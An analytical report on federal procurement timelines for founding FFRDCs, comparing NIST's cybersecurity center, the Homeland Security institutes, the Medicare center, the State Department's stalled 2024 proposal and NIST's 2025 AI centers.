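The FAR overhaul would have saved NIST almost no time. Under the new rule, a single notice on 22 April 2013 would have allowed NIST to sign a contract from 21 July 2013, one day before its actual comment period ended. But NIST could not have signed one that month because it had not yet written the request for proposals. The stricter reading of the rule, under which an agency must wait 90 days before inviting bids, would not have delayed NIST, which issued its request 345 days after the first notice.

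The overhaul would have spared the staff from drafting two more notices, which largely repeated the first. This would have saved perhaps a few days' work, plus whatever time the department needed to clear them for publication.

Abolishing the notice would have saved at most 91 days, or 18% of the total, and only if NIST had done no other work while it waited. But in June 2013 its staff were answering questions about the plan, and they must have already started work on the request for proposals they hoped to issue that summer.

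NIST could have made the larger saving under the old rules. It originally forecast that it would issue the final request on 22 July 2013, the day comments closed. If it had done so, and bidders and evaluators had then taken as long as they did in 2014, it would have awarded the contract on 8 January 2014, after 261 days instead of 515. This estimate is optimistic, because bidders who had not seen a draft might have asked for more time or written worse proposals that took longer to evaluate. It still suggests that better preparation before the first notice could have shortened the public part of the founding by several months, though some of the work would have moved to before the announcement.

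NIST could also have saved time by negotiating with only one organization. This would have reduced the time spent consulting possible bidders and shortened the 170 days from the final request to the award, although NIST would still have needed some of those days to agree on terms. It would also have lost its main defense against the charge that the center would be expensive.

The competition took about nine months from the partial draft to the award, or 14 months including the time NIST spent writing the draft. Either is shorter than the 18 months the Department of Energy has estimated for one of its laboratories. NIST had less to specify than an agency handing over a large laboratory, because it expected the center to have a few dozen projects and others were paying to renovate the building.

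### The size of the contract

MITRE's contract has a ceiling of $5 billion over 25 years. It has a first period of five years and four five-year options that NIST may take up. It is an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, which means the agency buys work through separate task orders. The ceiling limits the total value of those orders rather than setting a budget.

NIST placed three orders at the outset, for about $29.2 million.

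| Task order | Maximum price | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and carrying out projects for particular industries | $6.1 million | 2 years |
| Developing and demonstrating components that several industries can use | $5.5 million | 2 years |
| Managing operations and planning facilities | $17.6 million | 5 years |

These orders came to 0.6% of the ceiling. About 60% of the money was for running the center and planning its premises, and about 40% was for technical work.

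The ceiling is also far above what NIST planned to spend. At the minimum of $10 million a year that Dodson mentioned, 25 years would cost $250 million, a twentieth of the ceiling. The difference may leave room for other agencies, which can also order work from the FFRDC. Federal Compass counted $204 million in obligations, about 4% of the ceiling, in a record that appears to date from about 2020. The host center's managers have evidently been content with the arrangement, since NIST renewed the contract in 2024 for another five years, to 2029 (MITRE, 2024).

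### The first work

The FFRDC's first three orders took effect on 20 September 2014, the day after the award, according to the contract database Federal Compass. HigherGov, another contract database, lists the same date as the start of the largest order's period of performance. That day was a Saturday, so MITRE's staff probably began work the following week at the earliest.

NIST could start this quickly because it had written descriptions of the work for each of the three orders months in advance, and staff had presented them at the industry day in January. Bidders could therefore price the first orders in their proposals, and NIST did not have to begin a new negotiation after it picked a winner.

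The host center also mattered because MITRE's staff joined an organization that already had managers, company partners, projects and workspace. On 3 October, two weeks after the award, MITRE and the university system announced that they would support the center together (University System of Maryland, 2014, *USM, MITRE Partner to Operate New Cybersecurity R&D Center*). The permanent building took much longer and was dedicated on 8 February 2016, 507 days after the award (Kinling, 2016, *NIST and NCCoE Celebrate Move to Expanded Cybersecurity Facility*). If the FFRDC had needed that building before it could start, founding it would have taken about twice as long.

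The FFRDC's first result is harder to date because its staff work on the host center's projects under federal managers, and a guide that the center publishes may be partly the work of NIST employees and partner companies. Dodson expected an average project to last 18 to 24 months. On that estimate, a project that MITRE started from scratch in September 2014 would have ended between March and September 2016, around three years or more after NIST announced the FFRDC. Projects that the host center had begun before MITRE arrived could finish sooner, and MITRE's contribution to those was additional staff.

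## Centers for homeland security and health care, 2002 to 2016

Founding the Homeland Security Institute took 515 days, from 25 November 2002, when the Homeland Security Act became law, to 23 April 2004, when the Department of Homeland Security announced the institute's operator. NIST's cybersecurity center also took 515 days, ten years later. The match is coincidental but surprising, because Congress had ordered the department to create its institute, while NIST had to make its own case for a center.

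### The institute that Congress ordered

The Homeland Security Act of 2002 created the Department of Homeland Security. Section 305 allowed the Secretary to establish one or more FFRDCs. Section 312 required one, the Homeland Security Institute, whose duties included risk analysis and modeling to find weaknesses in the nation's critical infrastructure. *Department of Homeland Security* (Davey, 2003), a Congressional Research Service report, describes both sections and the department's preparations.

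The department publicly began its search for an operator on 10 September 2003. *Homeland Security Institute* (2003), a notice from the US Army Medical Research Acquisition Activity, invited interested organizations to email a description of their experience, in no more than 400 words, by 30 October. That Army office normally buys medical research. The department had opened only that year and was still combining parts of other agencies, which probably explains much of the wait and why it used the Army's contracting office.

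A second notice, the US Army Medical Research Acquisition Activity's *The Department of Homeland Security to Establish a Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (2003), gave about 3 December as the expected date for issuing the request for proposals and 18 January 2004 as the deadline. Seven organizations bid, and a team of government and private-sector experts compared their proposals. The department announced in *Analytic Services Incorporated (ANSER) Named to Operate the Homeland Security Institute* (2004) that it had chosen Analytic Services, a nonprofit known as ANSER.

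| Stage | Dates | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the law to the first notice | 25 November 2002 to 10 September 2003 | 289 | 56% |
| From the first notice to the request for proposals | 10 September to about 3 December 2003 | 84 | 16% |
| Bidders' preparation of proposals | About 3 December 2003 to 18 January 2004 | 46 | 9% |
| Evaluation and award | 18 January to 23 April 2004 | 96 | 19% |

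More than half the time had passed before the department approached possible operators. It then took 226 days to make an award, less than half as long as NIST took from its first notice.

### How much time the law saved

The department could skip the public notices because a law required the institute, but this saved very little time. If it had published three notices over 90 days starting on 10 September, the period would have ended on 9 December, six days after the request for proposals was due out and more than four months before the award. Staff could have written the request and received bids in the meantime.

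The law probably saved more time by settling whether the center should exist, a question NIST later had to debate with critics in public over its own center. In its September 2003 notice, the Army office asked only who wanted to run the institute. Davey reports that the Professional Services Council was arguing for private firms at the time, as it usually did, but Congress had already decided that the institute should exist.

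According to Davey, even with the law, the department still had to comply with the policy letter and the FAR section that govern new FFRDCs before it could ask for proposals. It could have used the statutory exemption to negotiate with a single organization, but it chose full and open competition, which took 142 days from the request for proposals to the award. NIST's competition took 170 days.

According to Davey, the original section 312 also required the institute to close three years after the Act took effect, and some people feared that this would deter the best recruits. The institute would have had to close in early 2006, less than two years after it opened. Congress later changed the limit, and the U.S. Code now gives the institute five years from its establishment. That was still an unusually short life for an FFRDC, so the department had to hold another competition within a few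 years.

### What the institute had when it opened

The institute opened with an operator, a contract and some money, but without most of its staff. ANSER planned to hire 120 full-time staff and was recruiting from universities, academies and the private sector, its chief operating officer, Carlos Marino, told Government Executive (*Homeland Security creates independent research center*, 2004). He called it a "fast and furious ramp up." Companies hoping to sell their products were already calling the institute, though it did not intend to deal with industry unless an agency asked it to.

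Its budget for the rest of the fiscal year, a little over five months, was $8.5 million, or about $20 million a year. That was in the middle of the $15 million to $30 million that Davey had predicted for the department's centers. The full contract was worth up to nearly $130 million over four and a half years, or about $29 million a year. ANSER and the department were to negotiate research projects and costs each year.

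The department's public records of the opening do not identify the institute's first completed study. The department expected studies to take from 30 days to more than a year, so the first result would have come in late May 2004 at the earliest. Staff were to work at the highest levels of classification, so outsiders may never have seen the first products. The department's fact sheet *Homeland Security Establishes Its First Government "Think Tank" Homeland Security Institute* (2004) lists planned work ranging from evaluating security measures and technologies to sending small teams of analysts into the field.

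By 2009 the institute had studied the Secure Border Initiative and the National Incident Management System, which sets out how agencies work together in an emergency. It had also looked in depth at the Advanced Spectroscopic Portal, a program to develop radiation detectors. Ervin Kapos, the official in charge of the department's FFRDCs, gave these examples to Biesecker, a reporter for the trade newspaper Defense Daily.

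ANSER had already run an FFRDC for the Air Force, but the government removed that center from its list in fiscal year 1977, according to NCSES. Few of the people involved were likely still at ANSER in 2004.

### Centers that the law only allowed

The department's next two centers rested on section 305, which gave it permission but no order, so this time it published the three notices.

One was the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, a laboratory for research on biological attacks. In the second notice, *Office of Research and Development; Proposed Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (2005), published on 31 May 2005, the department promised a request for proposals within about 90 days. In the third, on 20 July, the Department of Homeland Security (2005) postponed the request until it had reviewed the comments, which were due on 4 August. In both notices,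 the department warned that the Secretary might instead make the laboratory a "headquarters laboratory" under section 308 of the Act, after consulting the National Academy of Sciences on how to select it.

The other was the Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute, which advises the department on buying and building complex systems. The department announced the institute in April 2008 and published the second notice, *Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute (SEDI)* (2008), on 7 May. The department expected to award the contract that December.

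The schedule slipped while officials were writing the request for proposals, as NIST's did later. In June 2008 the department planned to issue the request in July and receive bids in September, according to Defense Daily. Instead, it published a first draft in September and a second on 3 November, with three days for comments. *Solicitation coming for DHS systems engineering R&D center* (Washington Technology, 2008) reported that the department then aimed to issue the final version by 10 November. The department awarded the contract to MITRE on 5 March 2009, 10 to 11 months after the first notice and about three months later than it had forecast.

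If the final request came out on time, about two thirds of that period had passed before bidders saw it. The share was also about two thirds at NIST, and 72% at the Homeland Security Institute. These were three different kinds of center, with different sponsors or legal authority, so the notice rule does not seem to explain the pattern. An agency needs a long time to decide what it wants from a new center and to write a request that outsiders can bid on.

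MITRE's new center started with less certain funding than the study institute. It had no annual core budget and was to be funded by task orders from the department's large purchasing programs, for up to 300 staff-years of work a year. The department planned to charge a fee of about 5% on those orders to pay for the center's own research. To let one center check another's work, the department barred any organization from running more than one of its FFRDCs, so ANSER could not hold both contracts.

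### The replacement of 2009

The department also had to replace the Homeland Security Institute, because its five-year term would end in April 2009. On 11 June 2008 the department published a notice to start the competition for a successor. It planned to award the contract in December, when ANSER's original contract was due to expire, and to give the new center about $10 million a year in core funding.

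This competition ran late too. On 30 November 2008 the department was still amending the request for proposals, with bids due on 2 January 2009 (*Homeland Security Studies and Analysis Institute Federally Funded Research and Development Center*, 2008). It chose ANSER again, and on 5 March it announced the Homeland Security Studies and Analysis Institute alongside MITRE's center. ANSER's contract was worth up to $269 million over five years, compared with $443 million for MITRE's.

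The replacement took 267 days from the first notice to the award, just under nine months. The comparison with MITRE's center is unusually direct because the same department bought both over much the same months, with the same contact person. The replacement started about two months later and finished on the same day, but the department may have held one award back to announce both together. If so, the real difference was smaller or larger than two months.

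ANSER's old institute stayed open until 25 April, 51 days after the award, so it overlapped with the new center, which could take over a working organization with its clients and unfinished studies. In 2004, ANSER had to start by hiring.

### The replacement of 2016

The second replacement took much longer. Early in 2015 the department invited organizations to describe their capabilities for a Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, with replies due by 23 February. In the notice, which CBRNE Central republished, the department said it planned to refocus the existing study center on operational analysis without changing its basic purpose or mission.

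Because that wording kept the purpose the same, the department could legally treat the center as a continuation under a new name and probably avoid going through the ten conditions again.

The Department of Homeland Security issued the request for proposals for a new center on 14 September 2015, with a ceiling of $500.3 million, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Issues RFP For FFRDC*. The Professional Services Council objected in a letter on 20 November, summarized in its *PSC Questions Scope of DHS FFRDC* (2015). It argued that acquisition studies, organizational studies, and studies of regulation, doctrine and policy were widely available from companies. It also noted that the department had spent far less than the $286 million ceiling on the previous center, and asked why it now needed $500 million. The council suspected that the purpose was to move work away from federal employees and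 competing contractors.

The department did not visibly narrow the scope. When RAND (2016) announced that it had won, its list of the center's seven areas of work included all the studies the association had objected to. Later spending also weakens the argument about the ceiling. The center spent $78 million on federally funded research in fiscal year 2024, and five years at that rate would come to $390 million. The spending does not show whether companies could have done the same work as well.

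On 30 June 2016, the Department of Homeland Security told bidders in *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (2016) to expect an award on about 31 August. The government's master list dates the new center to 15 September. Defense Daily's *RAND Wins $495 Million DHS Support Contract* reported that the award came on a Friday, which would make it 16 September. The contract was worth up to $494.7 million.

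The stage from the request for proposals to the creation of the center took 367 days, more than twice as long as at NIST. In its June notice to bidders, the department did not explain the delay. The trade association's letter may have caused some of it, but answering one letter would not have taken the nearly ten months that passed between the letter and the award.

The department could also take its time, whereas in 2009 it had faced a legal deadline because the old institute could not continue after April. ANSER's five-year contract of March 2009 would have ended in March 2014, but its center was still on the master list in June 2016, so the department must have extended or renewed the contract. It still had access to analysts while officials evaluated bids.

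### Whether replacement is quicker

The two replacements do not show that replacing a center is reliably quicker than founding one, because one took less time than any of the three foundings with known dates and the other took more.

| Center | Kind | Days from announcement to request for proposals | Days from request to award | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security Institute, 2004 | New | 373 | 142 | 515 |
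| Systems Engineering and Development Institute, 2009 | New | 194 to 223 | 115 | 309 to 338 |
| NIST's cybersecurity center, 2014 | New | 345 | 170 | 515 |
| Studies and Analysis Institute, 2009 | Replacement | At most 172 | At least 95 | 267 |
| Operational Analysis Center, 2016 | Replacement | At least 203 | 367 | At least 570 |

The figures for the Systems Engineering and Development Institute assume that the department issued the final request on 10 November 2008, as planned.

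Only the stage before the request for proposals looks shorter for a replacement center than for a new one, perhaps by a few months. This is probably because the sponsor already has a mission statement, a sponsoring agreement and years of experience with the work. A competition takes about as long whether or not a center already exists, and it can take longer if the existing operator keeps the work going.

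A sponsor that is content with its operator can renew the contract without a competition. On 25 September 2014 the department published *Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute (HSSEDI)* (2014), a notice justifying a new five-year contract with MITRE worth up to $516 million. The notice lists the same day as the award date, so no time passed between the public announcement and the contract, although officials had obviously prepared the renewal beforehand. In 2022, according to Defense Daily, the department likewise announced in advance that it planned to give RAND another five-year contract for the Operational Analysis Center.

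### The Medicare agency's center

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) gained an FFRDC, which MITRE runs, on 27 September 2012. The center first carried the agency's name and became the CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare on 15 August 2013, according to NCSES.

These dates are not enough to show how long the founding took, because the list leaves out the agency's notices, its request for proposals, and the first tasks it gave MITRE. The previous edition, the National Science Foundation's *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers (FFRDCs)* (2012), was current in July and does not include the center, which is consistent with the September date.

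Unless a law required the center, the ordinary reading of the 90-day notice rule means the first notice came no later than about 29 June 2012, which gives a rough lower limit of three months for the founding. The real figure is probably much higher, since the fastest of the wholly new centers with known dates took more than ten months.

The two operators also differed in how prepared they were. ANSER had last run an FFRDC in the 1970s and had to recruit most of the Homeland Security Institute's staff after winning the contract. In July 2012 MITRE was already running five FFRDCs, including one for the tax service and one for the federal courts, both of which worked on modernizing large administrative systems. It could probably have moved experienced people to the health center from the first day. Its quick start at NIST two years later makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

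The 2012 date seems safe to use as the opening date, because the "created" dates on the master list fall close to the contract award wherever both are known. The two dates are the same for NIST's center and apparently one day apart for the Operational Analysis Center. The list has the Homeland Security Institute starting on Monday 26 April 2004, three days after the department named ANSER, and the National Science Foundation's *Master Government List of 36 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2005) records the same start date.

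All four centers that agencies opened by contract between 2010 and 2016 opened in September. The federal fiscal year ends on 30 September, and agencies must normally commit single-year funding by then. This deadline may put more pressure on officials to finish than anything in the FFRDC rules, though four cases are few and not all of the contracts depended on single-year funding. If it does, an agency that misses one September may take much of another year to finish.

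### Every addition since 2000

Ten organizations have joined the master list since 2000. Six were entirely new, two replaced an earlier center, and two were observatories that split from existing ones.

| Center | Kind | Sponsor | Start date | Opening date | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security Institute | New | Department of Homeland Security | 25 November 2002 | 23 April 2004 | 17 |
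| National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center | New | Department of Homeland Security | By 31 May 2005 | No date found; between July 2005 and July 2012 | Unknown |
| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | New | Department of Homeland Security | April 2008 | 5 March 2009 | 10 to 11 |
| Homeland Security Studies and Analysis Institute | Replacement | Department of Homeland Security | 11 June 2008 | 5 March 2009 | 9 |
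| National Solar Observatory | Split | National Science Foundation | No date found | 1 October 2009 | Unknown |
| Judiciary Engineering and Modernization Center | New | Administrative Office of the United States Courts | No date found | 2 September 2010 | Unknown |
| CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare | New | Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services | No date found | 27 September 2012 | Unknown |
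| National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | New | NIST | 22 April 2013 | 19 September 2014 | 17 |
| Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | Replacement | Department of Homeland Security | By 23 February 2015 | 15 September 2016 | At least 18 |
| Green Bank Observatory | Split | National Science Foundation | No date found | 1 October 2016 | Unknown |

NCSES records that the Systems Engineering and Development Institute and the Studies and Analysis Institute together replaced the Homeland Security Institute. The table still counts the Systems Engineering and Development Institute as new, because Kapos called it brand new and the department had published the notices for a new FFRDC.

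An earlier claim has the same problem. Charles McQueary, who headed the department's science branch, called the Homeland Security Institute the first new government FFRDC in nearly a decade. But the Internal Revenue Service had opened one in October 1998, less than six years before. McQueary's claim holds only if that center counts as a successor to the Tax Systems Modernization Institute, which it replaced, rather than as a new FFRDC.

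The courts' center is the only one on the list that an executive agency did not sponsor. The FAR governs purchases by executive agencies, so the courts may not have had to publish notices. MITRE ran the center, which was still on the list in June 2016 but was no longer on it by February 2026. Since 2009, MITRE has won every wholly new center with a known opening date: the centers for the courts, the Medicare agency and NIST, and the Systems Engineering and Development Institute.

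The number of FFRDCs has grown slowly, from 36 in November 2003, by Davey's count, to 41 in February 2026. The net gain of five consists of the three centers that the Department of Homeland Security now sponsors, the Medicare agency's center and NIST's. No other sponsor has more centers than it had in 2003.

The most recent wholly new center is therefore NIST's, which opened on 19 September 2014, just over 12 years before December 2026. The list published in February 2026 has no later one. If the Operational Analysis Center counts as new, the gap is a little over ten years.

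## The State Department's proposed centers, from 2024

The State Department announced on 17 May 2024 that it intended to sponsor its first three FFRDCs. By August it had reduced the plan to a single center, and it arranged to meet possible operators online on 29 October. It does not appear to have publicly issued a request for proposals, made an award or cancelled the plan since then. The department was not among the sponsors on the master list of February 2026. The plan is the most recent known attempt by an agency without an FFRDC to establish one.

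### Why the department wanted its own centers

The department already used FFRDCs, but through the contracts of other agencies, such as the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security. Michael Derrios, then its senior procurement executive, described the drawbacks during the comment period in Federal News Network's *Why the State Department wants to set up federally-funded research and development*. Other agencies write their contracts for their own needs, so State sometimes had to cut its requirements to fit. Some agencies had also made State leave a contract when its orders used up too much of the contract's maximum value. Getting permission to use a contract could take months, because both agencies had to negotiate and sign documents.

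These complaints are about access, but the FAR's test is whether existing sources can meet the need. Unlike NIST, State did not claim in its notices that existing centers were inadequate, which would have been awkward because it was already using them. Derrios relied instead on the FAR's wording, which is about whether other sources can do the work "as effectively." He thought this gave the department broad latitude. On that reading, a center that has the skills but takes months to access might count as less effective.

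His other argument was that an FFRDC has special access to government information. For example, the bureau that protects American diplomats might give a center details of threats and ask it to develop a security device.

The formal case, made in the first notice, the Federal Register's *Proposed Establishment of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2024), was vaguer. The department wrote that it would need diplomats who use data to develop foresight, new partnerships, and a workforce at ease with digital tools. It tied these aims to the 2022–2026 strategic plan that Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, had introduced for the department and the US Agency for International Development.

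Derrios said in early 2024 that the department had received approval the previous October to sponsor its own centers, according to Federal News Network's *State Dept reshaping acquisition organization, processes*. That was about seven months before the first notice. He was already telling reporters that State would have its own group of FFRDC contractors, so one could put the start date a few months before 17 May, but the first notice is the earliest formal announcement and has an exact date.

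### From three centers to one

In its second notice, published on 5 August, the department kept most of the work from the first but turned the three centers into three focus areas of one center, under one contract.

| Center proposed in May | Main work | Focus area from August |
|---|---|---|
| Operational support | Planning purchases, analyzing operations, redesigning organizations | Global Operations and Acquisitions |
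| Emerging threats, concept exploration, experimentation and evaluation | Models, prototypes, test beds, comparing technologies | Diplomatic Innovation and Modernization |
| Information technology and cyber operations | Data systems, networks, cyber defense, systems engineering | Global CyberTech Solutions |

The department attributed the merger to internal comments and its work defining requirements. Derrios's staff were still asking the bureaus what they might order over five years, to set a ceiling for the contract. Two offices had contacted him within a month to ask whether the centers were open, and he told his interviewer that the department was "nowhere near being ready to go yet." The first notice had forecast a request for proposals for that same summer.

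The May plan also contained little about foreign policy, and none of the three lists of activities mentioned research on diplomacy itself. In its later request for information, the department added international policy analysis, multilateral diplomacy and the scanning of new science and technology to the first focus area.

Some supporters thought the merger was a mistake. Dan Spokojny heads fp21, a think tank that had proposed an FFRDC for diplomacy more than two years earlier, and on 6 August he brought together 75 diplomats, policymakers and academics to discuss the plan. *State Department FFRDC* (Spokojny, 2024) contains the comment that he and five others then submitted. They argued that no single organization was expert in all three fields of foreign policy, cybersecurity and purchasing, and that one contract might produce a bureaucratic center staffed by generalists. They preferred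 two centers, one for policy research under an influential policy office and one for operations research under the department's managers.

The department may have had administrative reasons for the merger, since a single contract requires only one competition and one sponsoring agreement. But a first-time sponsor that combines unrelated fields has to write one precise mission statement covering all of them.

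### Objections and replies

The department counted 34 comments by the 15 August deadline and answered them in three batches. At least 24 (71%) came from organizations interested in the work, so most commenters seem to have wanted the contract, as at NIST.

Ten comments arrived in time for the department's second notice. Besides the six from interested organizations, four raised points of substance:

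- One questioned whether the plan would expand the department and its budget. The department replied that it would pay for projects from existing appropriations or other funds, in areas it was already exploring, and would initially use its fund for shared procurement services to oversee the center.
- Another objected that the focus on technology duplicated the work of existing bureaus, and asked for attention to organizational development. The department answered that this belonged under operations and acquisitions, and that it still needed long-term research on information technology.
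- A commenter who proposed climate research learned that the department already planned to include it.
- The last suggested moving systems engineering from one center to another, which the merger had made irrelevant.

The next seven comments came from organizations that wanted to take part. The department published its replies on 19 August, in the third notice (Federal Register, 2024). One commenter had asked how businesses owned by disabled veterans could be involved, and the department pointed to the types of organization that may hold an FFRDC contract under the FAR. Those types include industrial firms if the center is an autonomous organization or a separate unit of the firm, so the reply did not entirely rule such businesses out.

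The third notice came out four days after the comment period ended, which the department attributed to a publishing delay. On 16 September it added a supplemental notice to answer the 17 comments that had arrived between 9 and 15 August (Federal Register, 2024). The department reported that two commenters found the scope unclear and six commented on matters such as the number of centers, the sponsoring bureaus and how to govern them. It referred the first group to a more detailed draft and promised the second that it would keep evaluating their ideas, but it did not reopen the question of whether to have one center or three.

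The sharpest criticism came from the Professional Services Council, which had also questioned NIST's plan. Its policy chief, Stephanie Kostro, called the State Department's plan "mission creep." She argued in Federal News Network's *State Department's R&D approach has industry puzzled* that some of the proposed work was inherently governmental, meaning only officials should do it, and that contractors could easily do some of the rest.

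Her objection was strongest for the operational support center. The department wanted it to develop purchasing policies, advise on the cost and schedule of acquisitions, and design human resources frameworks. Companies routinely sell this kind of advice, and it has little to do with research. Derrios asked the industry for some trust and promised that officials would check whether each order was really research and whether a company would be a better fit. But these checks would come after the centers were set up, and the bureaus that wanted the work would have an interest in seeing their orders pass.

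PubK Group, which covers government contracting, argued that duplicating what other departments already provide is an expensive way to get faster access. It also predicted that there would be few competitive solicitations for work that other agencies ordered through State's center.

Supporters also worried about funding, for the opposite reason. Spokojny and his co-signers feared that if individual offices had to pay for each study, the research would serve whoever had money. They wanted Congress to create a dedicated budget line, but the department assured another commenter that it could manage with its existing money.

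### The last public steps

After the notices, the department issued a *Request for Information (RFI)* (2024) asking organizations to describe their experience. The request was for planning only and left open whether a formal invitation to bid would follow. The department had posted a version by 16 September and replaced it with this one on the 23rd, with replies due on 2 October. Respondents had 15 pages to answer 17 questions, including whether they could work overseas and whether their staff held security clearances. Most support positions would require a clearance, some at the highest levels. A new operator without cleared staff could therefore have won the contract and still had to wait before doing much of the work.

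| Date in 2024 | Step | Days since first notice |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May | First notice: three centers, request for proposals expected in the summer | 0 |
| 5 August | Second notice: one center, request expected by the end of the year | 80 |
| 15 August | Comments close | 90 |
| 19 August | Third notice | 94 |
| 16 September | Supplemental notice | 122 |
| 2 October | Replies to the request for information due | 138 |
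| 29 October | Date set for the industry day | 165 |

On 23 October the State Department reminded organizations that had replied but not yet registered for the industry day to sign up. That reminder is the last procurement step on record.

Until then the department had moved faster than NIST, which held its industry day 261 days after its first notice. But NIST had published much of its request for proposals by its industry day, while State had only a draft scope of services. NIST issued its final request 84 days after its industry day. The same interval would have put State's final request on 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump took office.

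Neither the department nor the trade press appears to have explained the coincidence. The delays had begun earlier, while the administration that had proposed the center was still in office. The department gave up its summer forecast on 5 August, and its second forecast expired at the end of December.

Derrios, who signed all four notices, stayed on after the change of administration. ExecutiveGov's *Yemi Oshinnaiye, Mike Derrios Depart Federal Roles* gave his retirement date as 17 October 2025, and by December 2025 he was the new executive director of the Baroni Center for Government Contracting (2025) at George Mason University. He left almost a year after the industry day, so his departure doesn't explain why no request for proposals appeared before then.

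The department could still revive the plan. Its *DOS RFO Deviation Part 35* adopts the overhauled FFRDC rules, so a new attempt would need one notice instead of three. The department might argue that its 2024 notices still count, since the new rule sets a minimum wait before the contract and no obvious maximum. After a gap of more than two years, though, a cautious lawyer would probably want another notice and another 90-day wait.

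### What an unfinished attempt does to an average

The three wholly new centers with known start and opening dates took an average of 451 days, or about 15 months, using the midpoint of the range for the Systems Engineering and Development Institute. The master list leaves out every failed attempt, so this average covers only agencies that succeeded and may not be the time an official planning a new center should expect.

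No exact founding time can be given for the State Department's center. If the project is continuing, founding the center will take more than the 932 days that had passed by 5 December 2026, which makes this what statisticians call a censored observation. Using 932 days as a minimum raises the average of the four attempts to at least 571 days, and that figure grows with each day that passes. If the project has been abandoned, the center has no founding time and can't be included in the average.

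The median, the middle value when the cases are put in order, is less affected by State's missing opening date. It is 515 days for the three completed centers and remains 515 days with State added, whether the department opens its center next year or never. A median could still be calculated if one more attempt that never opened were found, but not if two were, because half of the six attempts would then have no opening date.

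Three of the four had opened within 17 months, and the fourth had not opened after 30. These figures are less misleading than an average, though four cases are too few to estimate the chance of failure. The sample leaves out the government's biodefense laboratory, whose opening date is unknown, and may miss attempts that agencies announced and then quietly abandoned. To find those, a researcher would have to follow each attempt forward from its first notice in the *Federal Register*.

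That search would also miss proposals that never reached a notice, and diplomacy has had several. Bruce Gregory, a member of the Public Diplomacy Council of America, lists them in *At last, State Moves Toward Public-Private Research on Diplomacy*. Defense Science Board task forces recommended an independent Center for Global Engagement in 2004 and again in 2007. A Brookings Institution report proposed a nonprofit trust in 2008, and in 2010 a group led by former secretaries William Perry and Condoleezza Rice met to write a business plan for another body. Not all of these would have been FFRDCs, and none has a start date, meaning a government announcement that it would create the body.

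Failures are even harder to count among units inside departments, because a minister who drops an institute before announcing it may leave no public record. An agency that abandons an FFRDC after its first notice does leave one, as State did.

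## Using an outside operator without founding a new FFRDC

The State Department has no FFRDC, but it can order work from centers that other agencies sponsor, as it was doing before it proposed its own. An agency that wants an outside operator's staff quickly can also sign an agreement with a nonprofit, outside the FFRDC rules. An agency that already sponsors a center can give it a new mission.

### Ordering work from an existing center

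Section 35.405 of the overhauled Federal Acquisition Regulation requires all work placed with an FFRDC to fit its "purpose, mission, general scope of effort, or special competency." This test is generous because the work has to fit only one of the four. A cybersecurity center could use any of them to justify testing whether an AI model can break into computer networks. For the same center to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, an agency would have to argue from the center's special competency, and a biodefense laboratory would be a more natural choice.

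The agency that places the order is a non-sponsor, which means it pays for specific work but is not a party to the sponsoring agreement. It must give the sponsor documents on whether the work would compete with private industry in the United States. If it uses the Economy Act, which lets one agency buy through another, it must also justify the order in writing. With the sponsor's permission, it may contract directly with the center, but it must then comply with the competition rules itself.

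None of this involves a public notice or a waiting period. But the sponsor still controls access, and the State Department found that getting permission could take months.

If its sponsoring agreement allows it, an FFRDC can also work for non-sponsors outside government, so an AI company could in principle pay one to test its model. This would be hard to reconcile with the center's duty to avoid conflicts of interest.

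Other agencies already order work through NIST's contract with MITRE for the cybersecurity FFRDC. HigherGov's *DOCSB134114CQ0010-1333ND25FNB770134* lists a 2025 order from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency worth up to $8.2 million. The order funds support for the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, a public catalog of known software flaws, and HigherGov estimates that the order employs 43 people full time. HigherGov's *DOCSB134114CQ0010-1333ND25FNB770131* lists a smaller order for up to $1.9 million of cybersecurity support for the Space Force.

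Both order numbers begin with the code for NIST's contracting office, which suggests that NIST's staff wrote the orders for the other agencies. The cybersecurity agency is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which sponsors another FFRDC run by MITRE. An agency may prefer another sponsor's contract even when its own department has a suitable center.

These two orders have nothing to do with testing AI. The nearest dated example that does came from NIST itself, the center's sponsor.

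### NIST's two AI centers, 2025

On 22 December 2025, NIST announced a $20 million award to MITRE for two centers, one to apply AI in manufacturing and the other to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. MITRE (2025) said its role is to operate both in partnership with NIST's experts, industry and universities.

According to HigherGov's *DOCSB134114CQ0010-1333ND25FNB770170* (2025), the center for critical infrastructure is a $9,885,000 order under the contract that NIST awarded MITRE in 2014, not a new FFRDC. NIST pays MITRE's costs plus a fixed fee, and HigherGov estimates that the order supports 52 full-time staff.

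| Date | Step | Days from announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | 152 before |
| 19 September 2025 | NIST's staff last edit the record of the order | 94 before |
| 30 October 2025 | The order takes effect | 53 before |
| 22 December 2025 | NIST announces both centers | 0 |
| 27 March 2026 | NIST is still designing pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity | 95 after |
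| 4 August 2026 | NIST reports that the manufacturing center has launched a project | 225 after |
| 29 October 2026 | The order ends, unless NIST has extended it | 311 after |

The contract work was fast. NIST wanted the centers to carry out recommendations in the AI Action Plan. If that plan prompted the order, NIST had the order nearly or entirely ready 58 days later, though it may have started work before the plan came out. It did not need a new competition because the 2014 one still counted. The staff also knew the procedure. Keith Bubar, who was the contact on NIST's FFRDC notices in 2013, approved the record of the new order.

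The order for this center took effect 53 days before the government announced the center, so its opening date comes before its start date under the definitions used for the FFRDCs. An order under an existing contract can stay out of public view while it is being prepared, much as an internal unit can.

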